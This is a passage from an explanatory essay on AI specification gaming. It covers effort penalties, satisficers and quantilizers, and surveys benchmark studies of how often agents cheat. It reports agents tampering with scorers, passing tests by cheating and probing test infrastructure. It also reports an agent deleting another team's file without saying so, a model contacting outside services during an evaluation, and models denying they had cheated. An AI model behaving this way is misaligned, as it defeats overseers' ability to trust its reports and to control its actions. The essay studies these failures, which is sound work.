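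Penalizing effort would give the broom a reason to stop. Suppose each further action loses the broom 0.0001 points and halves the remaining doubt that the goal is met. The first four actions would add 0.0005, 0.00025, 0.000125 and 0.0000625 to the probability that it is met, so the broom should stop after three. But this works only if the penalty covers every kind of effort. If it applies only to buckets the broom carries itself, the broom could enchant a second broom to carry them.

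The designer could also end the run as soon as a goal test passes, as in most of the experiments with learning agents. The broom then has no incentive to keep working, or to fill the cauldron at all if it can pass the test another way. How well this works depends on how hard it is to pass the test without filling the cauldron.

### Goals that are good enough

Another proposal is to have the agent *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing broom might accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. Once it is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full, stopping is an acceptable plan.

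The main objection is that a satisficer also accepts extreme plans. Flooding the workshop also gives at least a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron, so it counts as no worse than carrying a few buckets. The broom's choice depends on the order in which it happens to consider the plans. In *Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, or build one, because a maximiser is very likely to reach the threshold.

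Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) offers a more precise kind of limit. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, for example those a person might take in the same situation. The agent ranks these by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. For any harm that is never negative,

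expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary actions.

If a person filling a cauldron would flood the workshop once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would flood it at most once in 10,000 attempts. This limit holds even if the designer does not list floods or any other harm.

The guarantee weakens as the task gets harder. If only one ordinary plan in a million would work, q has to be about one in a million for the agent to be useful, and the agent may then be a million times as likely as a person to cause harm. The limit also applies only to a single choice, so an agent that quantilizes ten successive steps with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. The agent therefore needs to choose a whole plan at once, from a safe distribution of whole plans.

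Soares's broom is a thought experiment about an agent that reliably finds the highest-scoring plan, but trained agents often find plans that score much lower. For example, the language model that got as much credit for expressing uncertainty as for a right answer still answered many questions. Today's agents do sometimes keep trying to complete an impossible task, though. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage.

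### How often current agents game their tasks

The broadest recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

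Gray Swan tested 20 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four models with openly available weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. Small differences in the table could easily be chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, and Opus 5.5 probably cheats less than Opus 5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

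UK AISI found higher rates for leading models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. The rates were 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because it used another language model to detect cheating, and that model may have missed some. Most of the tested models would not admit to cheating, so asking them was not a reliable check either (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

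The two sets of rates are not directly comparable because the tasks, models and definitions of cheating differ. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. They also report that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases specification gaming. Such training usually rewards a model for passing a test, so it also rewards a model that finds a way to pass by cheating.

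### Whether stricter rules and richer tests help

Telling agents not to cheat has had mixed results. In one set of trials in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original prompt. It stayed at 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, fell to 70 per cent with a request not to "reward hack", and rose to 95 per cent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

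*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

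The strictest prompt reduced cheating overall by about three-quarters, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when told not to. Models also searched the web for solutions less and probed the test's own infrastructure more, so an evaluator who monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

Dreadnode changed the instructions but not the goal test, so its experiment is only indirect evidence about richer tests. Two benchmarks show more directly that richer tests remove the particular shortcuts they target. Zhu, Jin and colleagues corrected CVE-Bench's test for SLEEP commands and closed another gap, which reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. In ComtradeBench, comparing submissions with the true records cut the score for invented data from 0.987 to zero.

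Agents are more likely to find other shortcuts if they train against the new test. Over thousands of training attempts, an agent gets a reward each time it stumbles on a remaining gap, whereas an agent that takes the test only once has little chance of finding one. A test that compares results with the true answers also gives agents more reason to steal those answers, so the designer has to keep the answers and the scoring code out of the agent's reach, which SWE-Lancer failed to do.

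Tests with more conditions can also reject correct work, because each condition added to rule out a shortcut is another that an honest agent can fail. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, checks some results by looking for particular elements on live web pages. When the websites changed, 13 of its 46 browser problems stopped working, and the benchmark underestimated one leading agent's success rate on the browser problems by 28 percentage points. A designer should therefore run a known correct solution through the test, as well as an idle agent and a forged result.
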